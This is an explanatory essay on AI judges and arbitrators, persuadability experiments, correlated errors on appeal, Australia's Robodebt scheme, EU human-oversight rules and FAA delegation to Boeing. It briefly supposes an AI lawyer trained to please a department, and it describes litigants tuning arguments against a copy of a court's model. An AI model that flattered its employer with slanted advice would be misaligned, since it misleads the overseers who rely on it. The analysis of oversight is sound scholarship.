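According to a Washington Post column excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the judges' departures from the law in the war-crimes experiment can be read as either "manifest fallibility" or "superior wisdom".

Posner and Saran prefer to see the judges' apparent weakness as a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote this argument. Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o must be the worse judge because it decided as students do, unless students judge better than professionals. That does not follow, because professionals may be much better at assessing witnesses and running trials without being better at a short exercise on paper. Norton says she prepares for a decision by reading the briefs,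 doing her own research and talking to her clerks, which would be hard to fit into 50 minutes.

The car-accident judges probably departed from the law sometimes out of mercy and sometimes by mistake. Klerman and Spamann's 2021 working paper reports that many of them awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. But they did not favour the more sympathetic party, and applying an old rule in a state that has replaced it looks more like habit than kindness.

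Mercy is also harder to defend when judges do not disclose it. In the war-crimes case, sympathy for one defendant put the other at a disadvantage, although their legal positions were the same. The judges did not mention this sympathy in their reasons, so neither a defendant nor a higher court could have challenged it. Norton describes a more open way of dealing with a bad law. She follows the law, but she may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider.

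Designers could build an AI judge that applies the law and reports every case in which the result looks unjust, much as the housing clerks told their supervisor about the hospital patients. The patients whose cases had already come up would still lose their money, and the reports would achieve nothing unless somebody with the power to change the rule had to answer them. A human judge who quietly bends the rule protects the patient in court that day but leaves the rule in place for everyone else.

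### Better advocates win more often

A judge should be open to good arguments without simply siding with the more skilful advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how much an AI judge's decision depends on who argues the case.

Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Competent lawyers could therefore defend either answer. Four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. In each trial, an AI judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner. The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would have won about half its cases if skill made no difference. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 AI judges, some of which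 were the same model given different amounts of time to reason.

Suppose two advocates meet in *n* trials and win *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> of them. The judge's persuadability for that pair is:

*p*<sub>2</sub> = |*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>| / 2*n*

Persuadability is the distance between an advocate's success rate and 50 percent. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25. The measure runs from 0, when both advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Suttle and Lillis calculated a judge's overall score by adding up the differences in wins for all six pairs of advocates and dividing by twice the total number of trials.

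The advocate's identity affected the decisions of all 20 judges. Stronger advocates typically won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won from 63 to more than 90 percent of the time against the weakest.

Raising the chance of winning a $100,000 dispute from 50 to 71 percent is worth $21,000, so a litigant could gain by spending nearly that much on a better advocate. The advocates in the experiment were ordinary commercial models that either side could have used. The advantage would be more troubling if one side had a model that the other couldn't get, or could afford far more preparation. A rich litigant who knew which model the court used could write a thousand versions of an argument, test each on a copy of that model, and file the one that won most often, which would be impossible with a human judge.

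A low persuadability score can be a sign of poor judgment. GPT-5 nano, a small model, appeared to be the hardest judge to persuade when it did little reasoning. But when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, the model changed its decision in 58 percent of trials. Good advocates failed to persuade it mainly because it could not tell good arguments from bad ones. The most consistent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still changed its decision in 11 percent of trials, although the order of the arguments has no legal significance.

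In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first decided cases without hearing any arguments, then read an argument for the other side. It changed its answer in 11 to 18 percent of trials when it saw only the argument, but in 55 to 66 percent when the argument came as a reply to its earlier decision. A court that let an AI judge announce a provisional ruling and then heard only from the loser would make that judge much easier to sway.

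The study does not compare AI judges with human judges. Suttle and Lillis had human experts rate the strength of arguments, but not decide the cases. Litigants already pay more for better lawyers, presumably because human judges are persuadable too. Part of the advantage may be proper, since advocates did slightly better when they knew the arguments lawyers had made in the real case. If human judges gave the stronger advocate the same 71 percent, AI judges would add no new unfairness. Testing this would require real judges to decide the same cases on the same pairs of arguments.

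### An appeal to the same model

Courts expect some wrong decisions and rely on appeals to correct them. Appeals work best when the appeal court makes different mistakes from the trial court.

Suppose an AI trial court decides 100 cases wrongly and the loser appeals in each. An independent appeal court that catches 80 percent of errors would correct 80 and leave 20. If the appeal court instead runs the same model and would make 75 of the same mistakes, it upholds those 75. It still catches 80 percent of the other 25, so it corrects 20 and misses 5, leaving 80 wrong decisions in total.

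Another level of review helps very little if it has the same blind spots as the earlier ones. In the table, each later check catches 80 percent of the errors it does not share.

| Errors the later checks share with the trial court | Left after one appeal | Left after a further review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 44 | 33 |
| 75 | 80 | 76 |

The courts' statistics would also mislead anyone supervising them. The independent appeal court overturns 80 decisions, while the court with the shared model overturns 20. A minister who saw reversals fall from 80 to 20 might conclude that the trial court had improved.

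The figure of 75 is only an assumption, and the real number would depend on why the model went wrong. If the order of the arguments determined its decision, a second run with the order reversed might expose the problem. This check would take little compute, so a court could run it in every case and send the inconsistent ones to a person. But if the model had learned a legal rule incorrectly, every copy would probably repeat the mistake. An argument that a litigant had tuned to the trial judge would also work on appeal.

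### Using different developers' models

Using another developer's model for appeals could correct more errors, but that model also has to be good. If it shared only 30 of the trial court's errors and caught 80 percent of the rest, 44 wrong decisions would remain, compared with 80 if both courts used the same model. If it caught only 40 percent of the rest, 72 would remain. The gap between GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout in the car-accident experiment suggests that a court could easily give up too much accuracy for the sake of variety.

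Models from different companies may also share tendencies. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. The models often disagreed, and only three cases produced the same verdict every time. However, each model played 12 jurors with different political views, so much of the disagreement may have come from the roles. When the defendant made a statement to the jury, 15 of the 20 models became slightly harsher on average, and those 15 came from seven developers. This may not be a mistake, since human jurors sometimes react the same way, but it shows that buying a model from another company doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

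Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing which models decide cases is itself a legal judgment, because models differ in how they treat a broken contract. A government that chose the models for both the trial court and the appeal court could influence the law without changing a statute. It would be safer for the appeal court to choose its own models.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, identifies a kind of correlated failure that using different software would not fix. He imagines an authority far more intelligent than the people it governs. Courts, legislatures and auditors normally check an authority in separate ways, but each needs people who can understand what it did and judge whether it was right. If nobody can, all of these checks weaken together.

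Rost's argument is theoretical, and today's legal models are much easier to follow than the authority he imagines. But it shows why a second model is only a partial check. When two models disagree, people can see that something needs attention even if they understand neither answer. They still have to work out which answer is right, and if they can't, they can only pick the model they trust more. If both models make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to warn anyone. A court that used two models would therefore still need judges who could decide a case from the full file, both to settle disagreements and to check a random sample of the cases in which the models agreed.

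### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

AI has come closest to deciding real cases in arbitration, a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), the largest private provider of such services, launched its AI arbitrator in September 2025. It handles only construction disputes that the parties can argue on documents alone. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) and Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* describe how it works:

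1. All parties opt in. The party bringing the claim pays $2,500, which covers the administration and the human arbitrator.
2. The parties submit their statements, evidence and legal authorities.
3. The AI summarises the case, and both sides check the summary and comment on it.
4. A human arbitrator, whom either side can reject, reviews the summary and the comments.
5. The AI prepares a legal analysis and a draft award.
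6. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and issues the award.

The human arbitrator is responsible for the result. According to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), the AAA considers the tool "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complex factual issues, and planned to extend it to other kinds of dispute later in 2026.

The AAA's early testing suggests that the tool could cut costs by 35 to 45 percent and time by 20 to 25 percent, compared with ordinary documents-only construction arbitration. These estimates come from the service's seller and don't measure whether the awards are right. It would be more useful to know how often the human arbitrator changes the outcome in the AI's draft.

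Mondaq notes that the AAA had not published firm guidance on how thoroughly the arbitrator must review the draft. The fee may limit the review. If $1,500 of it went to an arbitrator who normally charges $500 an hour, it would pay for three hours, too little to read a long construction file properly. The draft may also influence the arbitrator. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, warn that seeing any single answer can anchor a person's thinking, even if the answer is random. They cite an experiment in which an arbitrary number affected sentencing at least as much as precedent did. The AAA could reduce this risk by having the arbitrator write down a provisional outcome before opening the AI's draft.

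The parties' consent is the strongest protection in this design, because anyone who distrusts the AI can use the traditional process. That protection would be weaker if companies wrote consent into standard contracts with customers or employees. American courts seldom overturn an arbitration award for a mistake of law, so a careful human arbitrator may be the only person who could correct the AI.

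The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI arbitrator's reasoning to give one party a non-binding decision based on its own submissions (American Arbitration Association, 2026). This could help people settle weak cases early and cheaply, but it could also let a well-funded party refine its argument before the real case. Suttle and Lillis's results suggest that this advantage would be worth paying for.

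Other companies want AI to decide cases without a human. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, advertise an AI arbitrator called Arbitrus. They say it automates all dispute resolution and performs as well as human arbitrators, for a flat $10,000 compared with $100,000 now. They expect private systems like theirs to gradually outcompete public courts. Their claims are a sales pitch, but the prediction describes a real risk. If businesses stopped using public courts, they would have less reason to lobby for funding them, and people who could not choose arbitration would depend on whatever courts remained.

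### Whether people would accept the decisions

A judgment settles a dispute only if the losing side generally accepts it. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that, in a survey, arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who did not. People who already trust AI are also more likely to use it, so this difference does not establish that using AI builds trust, as the title implies it does. The survey is also weak evidence of whether the public would accept AI judgments, because professionals who know how to check the tool may react differently from a tenant who has just lost a home.

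In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) argues that much of the public may be unable to accept AI judges that are less accurate than human ones, but that the case for AI judges would be much stronger if they proved more accurate. That seems plausible for disputes with a clear answer, such as the accident under Wyoming's rule. The argument doesn't help with the split appeals that Suttle and Lillis used, because even expert judges disagreed about the right answer and nobody could show that the AI had found it. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to AI most often in these hard cases.

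Accuracy may not be enough to give an AI's ruling authority. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), by James Grimmelmann and colleagues, argues that a ruling gets its authority partly from the social practices around judging, not just from reading like a judicial opinion. A model can imitate the opinion without taking part in those practices.

*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports a lecture in which Posner objected that AI systems can't reliably explain their decisions, because the reasons they give may not be what produced the result. The war-crimes judges had the same problem, since their written reasons left out the sympathy that seems to have moved them. Posner's better argument concerned cases so evenly balanced that either side could fairly win. He compared deciding them to flipping a coin, and wanted a human to do it "so we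 can argue about it". A human judge is no more accurate than a machine in such cases, but the public can criticise the judge by name and, in the many American states that elect judges, vote the judge out.

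## Australia's Robodebt scheme: benefit decisions without staff checks

Few people who disagree with a benefits office ever see a judge, so they depend on the office to get its own decisions right. Between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government used a crude calculation, which it soon automated, to claim money back from people who had received benefits. According to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026), the scheme raised 794,000 false or legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Terry Carney, a legal scholar, sat on the tribunal that heard appeals and ruled against the scheme while it was running.

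### How the scheme created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to Centrelink, the part of the Department of Human Services that paid benefits, while the tax office held annual totals from employers. If the two didn't match, the recipient might have under-reported or there might be an innocent explanation. Officers used to check each file to find out, and they checked about 20,000 a year, according to the official inquiry's overview (reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

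Under Robodebt, the department stopped doing that investigation. It wrote to ask recipients to explain the mismatch. If they did not reply, it spread the annual total evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as their actual earnings for each fortnight. Staff applied the method by hand in the first year. Software took over in July 2016, and the department was soon raising 20,000 debts a week.

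Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then gets no shifts for the next 13 and lives on benefits. She stays on her employer's books, so the tax record shows A$26,000 for the whole year. Suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200.

| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
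| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due according to averaging | none claimed | A$200 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,200, although she reported her income correctly and received exactly what the law allowed.

Officers had occasionally used averaging before, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been steady. Human Services had good reason to know that averaging was unreliable without such evidence. When it tested the method in 2014, just over 95 percent of the averaged debts differed from the amounts its staff had calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

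### Why the checks failed

A separate Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law and policy. Its lawyers advised in 2014 that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a brief stating that the plan needed new legislation. The submission that reached a cabinet committee a month later did not mention averaging and stated that the method for calculating overpayments would not change. The inquiry concluded that Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, had set out to mislead the cabinet. It also found that the head of his department, Kathryn Campbell, knew the submission was misleading and said nothing.

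Front-line staff saw the problem in their daily work. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor, a help desk and two directors that the process missed information needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 she wrote to Campbell, who did not engage with her concerns. By then software was sending out letters without needing Taylor's permission, so she could not hold them up by questioning them, unlike the Korean colonel, who held up an operation by questioning a helicopter flight that needed his permission.

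The department left it to recipients to disprove their debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that gave no reason for the debt and, during some periods, no telephone number. Centrelink also refused to review some debts unless people produced payslips or bank statements. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of recipients did not respond to the department, far more than it had assumed, but it continued anyway. Some people with alleged debts died by suicide, and by July 2017 the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, knew that two families had named the scheme as a factor.

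Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but only after two internal reviews. Carney calculates that about one debt in 2,000 got that far. Around 210 tribunal decisions went against the scheme, including one in March 2017 that explained why averaging was unlawful. The government complied in each case and never appealed. The tribunal held first-level hearings in private and did not publish the rulings, but an appeal would have made them public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the inquiry's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

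The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had a good chance to end the scheme in early 2017. Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice from him and sent new advice instead, which said that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. One of the original lawyers had written the new advice under pressure. When the ombudsman's office asked about Morrison's brief, the department handed over the old advice too, but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed its process. The ombudsman's report relied on an assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then quoted the report to defend the scheme.

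### What stopped it

Publicly funded legal aid lawyers eventually took the dispute to the Federal Court. When Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the department wiped her debt, which left the court with little to decide. It also reduced Deanna Amato's debt to almost nothing after she sued, but it had already taken her tax refund, so she could still claim interest on that money. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded her case. The court declared that the department had no evidence that could support the debt.

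A class action covered everyone else. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the government settled it in 2020 and agreed to cancel or refund all debts based on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the judge who approved the settlement in 2021 as saying that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing its rulings.

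After the government changed in 2022, a Royal Commission (a public inquiry that can compel witnesses) spent nearly a year establishing what officials had known. In September 2024, the claimants' lawyers appealed against the first settlement, and the Federal Court approved a new one on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the amounts of both settlements.

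| Cost to the government | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Debts refunded or cancelled | 1,751 |
| First settlement | 112 |
| Further compensation, 2026 | 475 |
| Claimants' legal costs, 2026 | 13.5 |
| Running the new settlement, at most | 60 |
| Total | 2,411.5 |

Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered for the new compensation. It works out at an average of A$3,800 each. The first payments were due from October 2026, but people who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

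Few individuals have faced consequences. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people referred by the Royal Commission, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence (IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*), but later reversed that decision. In March 2026, its *Operation Myrtleford* found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because criminal courts could not use their key admissions.

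### What the case suggests about capable AI

Robodebt's software did little more than compare two records and divide by the number of fortnights. A capable AI system could have requested payslips, detected that a worker's shifts had stopped, and identified within seconds that averaging gave the wrong answer. The scheme is therefore weaker evidence that AI would make bad benefit decisions than of what officials may do when mistakes are easy to make and hard to challenge. Raising 20,000 debts a week with the old investigations would have taken about fifty times as many investigators, and no minister looking for savings would have hired them.

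A more capable system might have been more dangerous if the same officials had used it. People with payslips could see why their debt was wrong, but a mistake in a long, plausible assessment would be harder to find. One lawyer contradicted her earlier advice under pressure from a colleague. An AI lawyer trained to please the department might have written the new advice without any pressure, in which case nobody could have testified about how it came to be written.

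Robodebt also suggests that keeping human staff is not enough of a safeguard. The scheme had lawyers, managers and front-line officers throughout, and many of them recognised the problem. Those who objected could not stop the debts, and several of those who could have stopped them were protecting their careers. Human Services had to hire large numbers of temporary workers to answer the telephones after its website failed, so the scheme still employed many people, but it had removed the investigative work that had made staff useful.

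### Requiring a person to approve each decision

Staff who must follow an unlawful rule will produce the same debts as the software, but more slowly, so the usual remedy of having a person approve every automated decision would not prevent those debts. Staff had already applied averaging by hand in 2015. In early 2017 Tudge introduced a similar check by restoring a manual step before the software could calculate a debt from averaged income, and the scheme then ran for more than two and a half years. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts 681,292 reviews under the programme that began in early 2017, and notes that most of the people affected were targeted after that point.

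Proper checking would also have used up most of the savings. If finding the payslips and recalculating a debt took three hours, checking 20,000 debts a week would take 1,600 full-time staff. If reviewers spent five minutes on each debt, 45 people could do the work, but they could only confirm that the software had done the division correctly.

Experiments suggest that reviewers often miss errors even when they are free to reject them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave AI advice on six medical cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who received correct advice scored about 85 percent, while those who received wrong advice in three of the cases scored about 73 percent. Part of that gap reflects the correct advice that the second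 group did not get in those three cases, since the study had no group working without AI. Still, training did not enable these doctors to set the bad advice aside.

How an agency organises the review may also matter. Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues tested 2,784 people on a data-labelling task in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). Requiring some participants to correct each AI suggestion they marked as wrong made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A clerk with a weekly target has the same reason to approve a debt if rejecting it means filling in a form, although a benefits decision is much more serious than an online labelling task.

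People may defer to advice whatever its source. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. They reported in 2023 that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary of algorithms. If the result holds generally, a human supervisor's draft decision would need the same scrutiny as a machine's.

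The usual case for having staff approve each decision gets even weaker as AI improves. A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI at the task, but worsened them when the AI was better. An agency with an excellent system could therefore argue that its reviewers were adding mistakes. The stronger reason to keep people with real authority is that somebody outside the department must be able to stop it from using an accurate system for an unlawful purpose, and approving one file at a time doesn't give anyone that power.

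Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight expected of them. The policies then legitimise bad systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard and blame that person when something goes wrong. An online experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024) is consistent with this concern. Participants were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its recommendations, but were least likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate.

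Robodebt also fits it. The Royal Commission accepted that Tudge had partly wanted to improve the system, but found that his 2017 changes also served to repair its public image and avoid scrutiny of averaging. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed form of oversight works, and would let the public review and approve that case. Human Services would have struggled to pass such a test if it had been forced to disclose its own 95 percent figure.

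Forbidding people to intervene is no better. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, describes an Australian government tool that decides how much home care an older person receives. The tool often underestimates people's needs, and the assessors are not allowed to correct its results.

### The European Union's oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more careful than a rule that only requires human approval. Its list of high-risk uses includes public authorities' decisions to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on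 a machine's output. Agencies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act does not require a person to approve each benefit decision. Its closest requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Public bodies must describe their oversight arrangements before they first use a high-risk system, but they do not have to prove that their overseers catch mistakes, which Green would require. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection if trained doctors still follow bad advice.

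The EU's AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. Under the Act, an AI system must infer how to produce its outputs, and the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The harm to a recipient is the same whichever kind of software is used, so a law about automated benefit decisions should also cover software that does simple arithmetic.

The duty was due to apply to benefits systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027. The 2024 Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

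### Appeals that could have ended it sooner

The tribunal identified the flaw in Robodebt long before the Federal Court did, but its rulings helped only the people who had appealed. Publishing them would have let other recipients and their lawyers use the same argument. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing significant rulings. A new tribunal that opened in October 2024 can publish them without names, but it still chooses which ones to publish. It had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July.

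Publicity alone might not have stopped the scheme. Newspapers were reporting many complaints about it by early 2017, and Carney set out the legal case against it in a journal article in April 2018. That August, an outside law firm sent Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. A stronger rule would require the agency, within perhaps 60 days of an adverse ruling, either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. If that rule had applied to the March 2017 ruling, the government would have had to defend averaging in public or abandon it by that May, and most of the people the scheme targeted would never have received a letter.

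An automatic pause would deal with an agency that ignores such a deadline. For example, the law could suspend a method after the tribunal had overturned ten decisions for the same reason, and keep it suspended until a court had ruled on it. Robodebt lost around 210 times. The rule would have to count cases that the agency dropped, or the agency could avoid the limit by wiping the debt of anyone who sued, as happened with Masterton. It would also have to count cases in which the agency delayed a formal decision to prevent an appeal, which Carney says Human Services did.

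A pause that relied only on appeals would miss errors that nobody challenged, and it would fail if the tribunal used the same AI model as the agency and shared its mistakes. An independent auditor could avoid both problems by redoing a random sample of decisions from the original records. At the error rate Human Services found in 2014, about 19 in a sample of 20 averaged debts would have been wrong.

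Australian agencies have since shown that pausing is practical. Social Services chose to suspend recovering some debts after a tribunal ruling in 2024, and the employment department chose to pause automated benefit cancellations when it realised that they did not match the law. The new tribunal's president can refer a systemic problem to ministers and a review council. The department concerned must then report on its response within three months, but the procedure does not require it to stop. After the first such referral, the council decided not to hold an inquiry.

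Putting the burden of proof on the agency would have prevented most of the harm before any appeal. The casual worker in the example would owe nothing unless Human Services could show what she had earned in each fortnight, which it could not do from an annual total. Her failure to reply would not create a debt, as it did under Robodebt. Some people who had been overpaid would keep the money because the agency couldn't find their records. Capable AI would reduce this loss by making payroll records cheaper to collect and check, so an agency would have less excuse for leaving that work to the recipient. The Royal Commission made a narrower recommendation, that the agency should generally not collect a debt while the person disputes it.

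All of these protections depend on somebody bringing a case. The average Robodebt was about A$2,200, too little to justify paying a lawyer, even though the debts together came to A$1.75 billion. Legal aid solved this problem by using one small debt as a test case for the rest. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider this work when it next set legal aid funding, but Carney points out that no law stops a future government from barring legal aid bodies from public-interest cases, as governments have done before. Funding claimants' lawyers through a fixed levy on the money an agency tries to recover would be harder to cut quietly, and the fund would grow as the agency sought more money. A levy of 0.5 percent on the Robodebts would have raised nearly A$9 million.

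## US aviation and transport rules: analysis done by manufacturers and by AI

The officials who ran Robodebt had their own figures showing that averaging was unreliable, but a safety regulator often knows less, because most of the people who understand a new aircraft work for the company that built it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore lets manufacturers' employees do much of its checking. Its parent, the US Department of Transportation, has begun using AI to draft rules. Both arrangements carry a risk of capture, but scholars disagree about how capture happens and how to prove it.

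### How regulators come to serve an industry

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain their own regulation, which works mainly for their benefit. Politicians use the government's power to keep out new competitors or fix prices, in return for votes and money. The public pays, but each person pays too little to organise against it. Suppose a rule costs 100 million travellers $2 a year each and gives ten airlines $20 million a year each. The airlines all have a reason to hire lobbyists, while $2 gives no traveller a reason to spend an afternoon opposing the rule. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares and had not allowed a single new major airline since Congress created it in 1938.

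In 1978 Congress voted to end those controls, although most of the large airlines wanted to keep them. Stigler's theory does not easily explain why an industry would lose controls it had secured. The theory also fits price regulation better than safety regulation, because crashes drive away customers, so airlines have their own reasons to want safe aircraft.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss say they think critics allege capture too easily. They would require a critic to show what the public interest demanded, that policy shifted away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately caused much of that shift. A rule that pleases an industry may just be a good rule. Their standard protects regulators from careless accusations, but it is hard to meet because proof of intent is usually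 in company files. It also does not cover an agency that drifts towards an industry's view without anyone planning it.

In 2010 the law professor Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for a problem that the law encourages. American courts expect an agency to deal with every significant comment on a proposed rule, but nothing limits how much anyone may submit, so companies can send thousands of pages of technical objections. The agency's staff must work through them or risk losing in court, and groups with less money give up. Wagner and two colleagues later studied 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry had filed about 81 percent of the comments and public-interest groups about 4 percent. Those figures don't show that companies set out to overwhelm anyone, because a company may need 500 pages to explain things about its refinery equipment that the agency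 needs to know.

### How the FAA delegates certification

The FAA must certify the design of a new aircraft model before airlines can carry passengers in it. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The law lets the FAA delegate work on both. For decades it appointed individual engineers who worked for the manufacturers but answered to FAA staff. In 2005 it created a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, which authorises a whole company instead. The company sets up a unit of its own employees to act for the FAA, and they report to the company's managers.

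For each part of the design, the manufacturer proposes a plan for showing that it meets the rules. The FAA decides which plans to check itself and leaves the rest to the company's unit, whose members review the tests and calculations and sign that the design complies. The FAA then issues the certificate. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45 staff.

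### The 737 MAX's flight-control software

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that Boeing had sold since the 1960s. Its larger engines sat further forward, which could tip the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

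An investigation by the House of Representatives' transportation committee (2020) and reports by the department's inspector general traced how the flaw got past both Boeing's unit and the FAA:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed four seconds. At least four members of the unit knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the FAA.
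- In 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A member of the unit agreed.
- In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail's control surface about four times as far. FAA test pilots knew, but the FAA engineers who decided how much work to delegate did not.
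- The same year, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing had promised one airline $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training, so it had an interest in making MCAS look minor. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the unit's members who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

The case only partly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture. Few people would dispute what the public interest required, and in 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But deceiving a regulator is not the same as capturing it, and Congress had pressed the FAA to delegate more. The FAA's reliance on an interested party for facts explains more of what happened. The people who knew about the danger worked for Boeing, so FAA officials could make the wrong decision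 without favouring the company.

That explanation does not account for what the FAA did after the first crash. In December 2018 the agency's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had warned pilots and was waiting for Boeing to change the software, and its leaders let the aircraft keep flying. The agency grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

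### The 2020 reform and Boeing's position in 2026

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person who joins a unit like Boeing's, and must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical systems. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The Act forbids company managers to interfere with the unit's work, and protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

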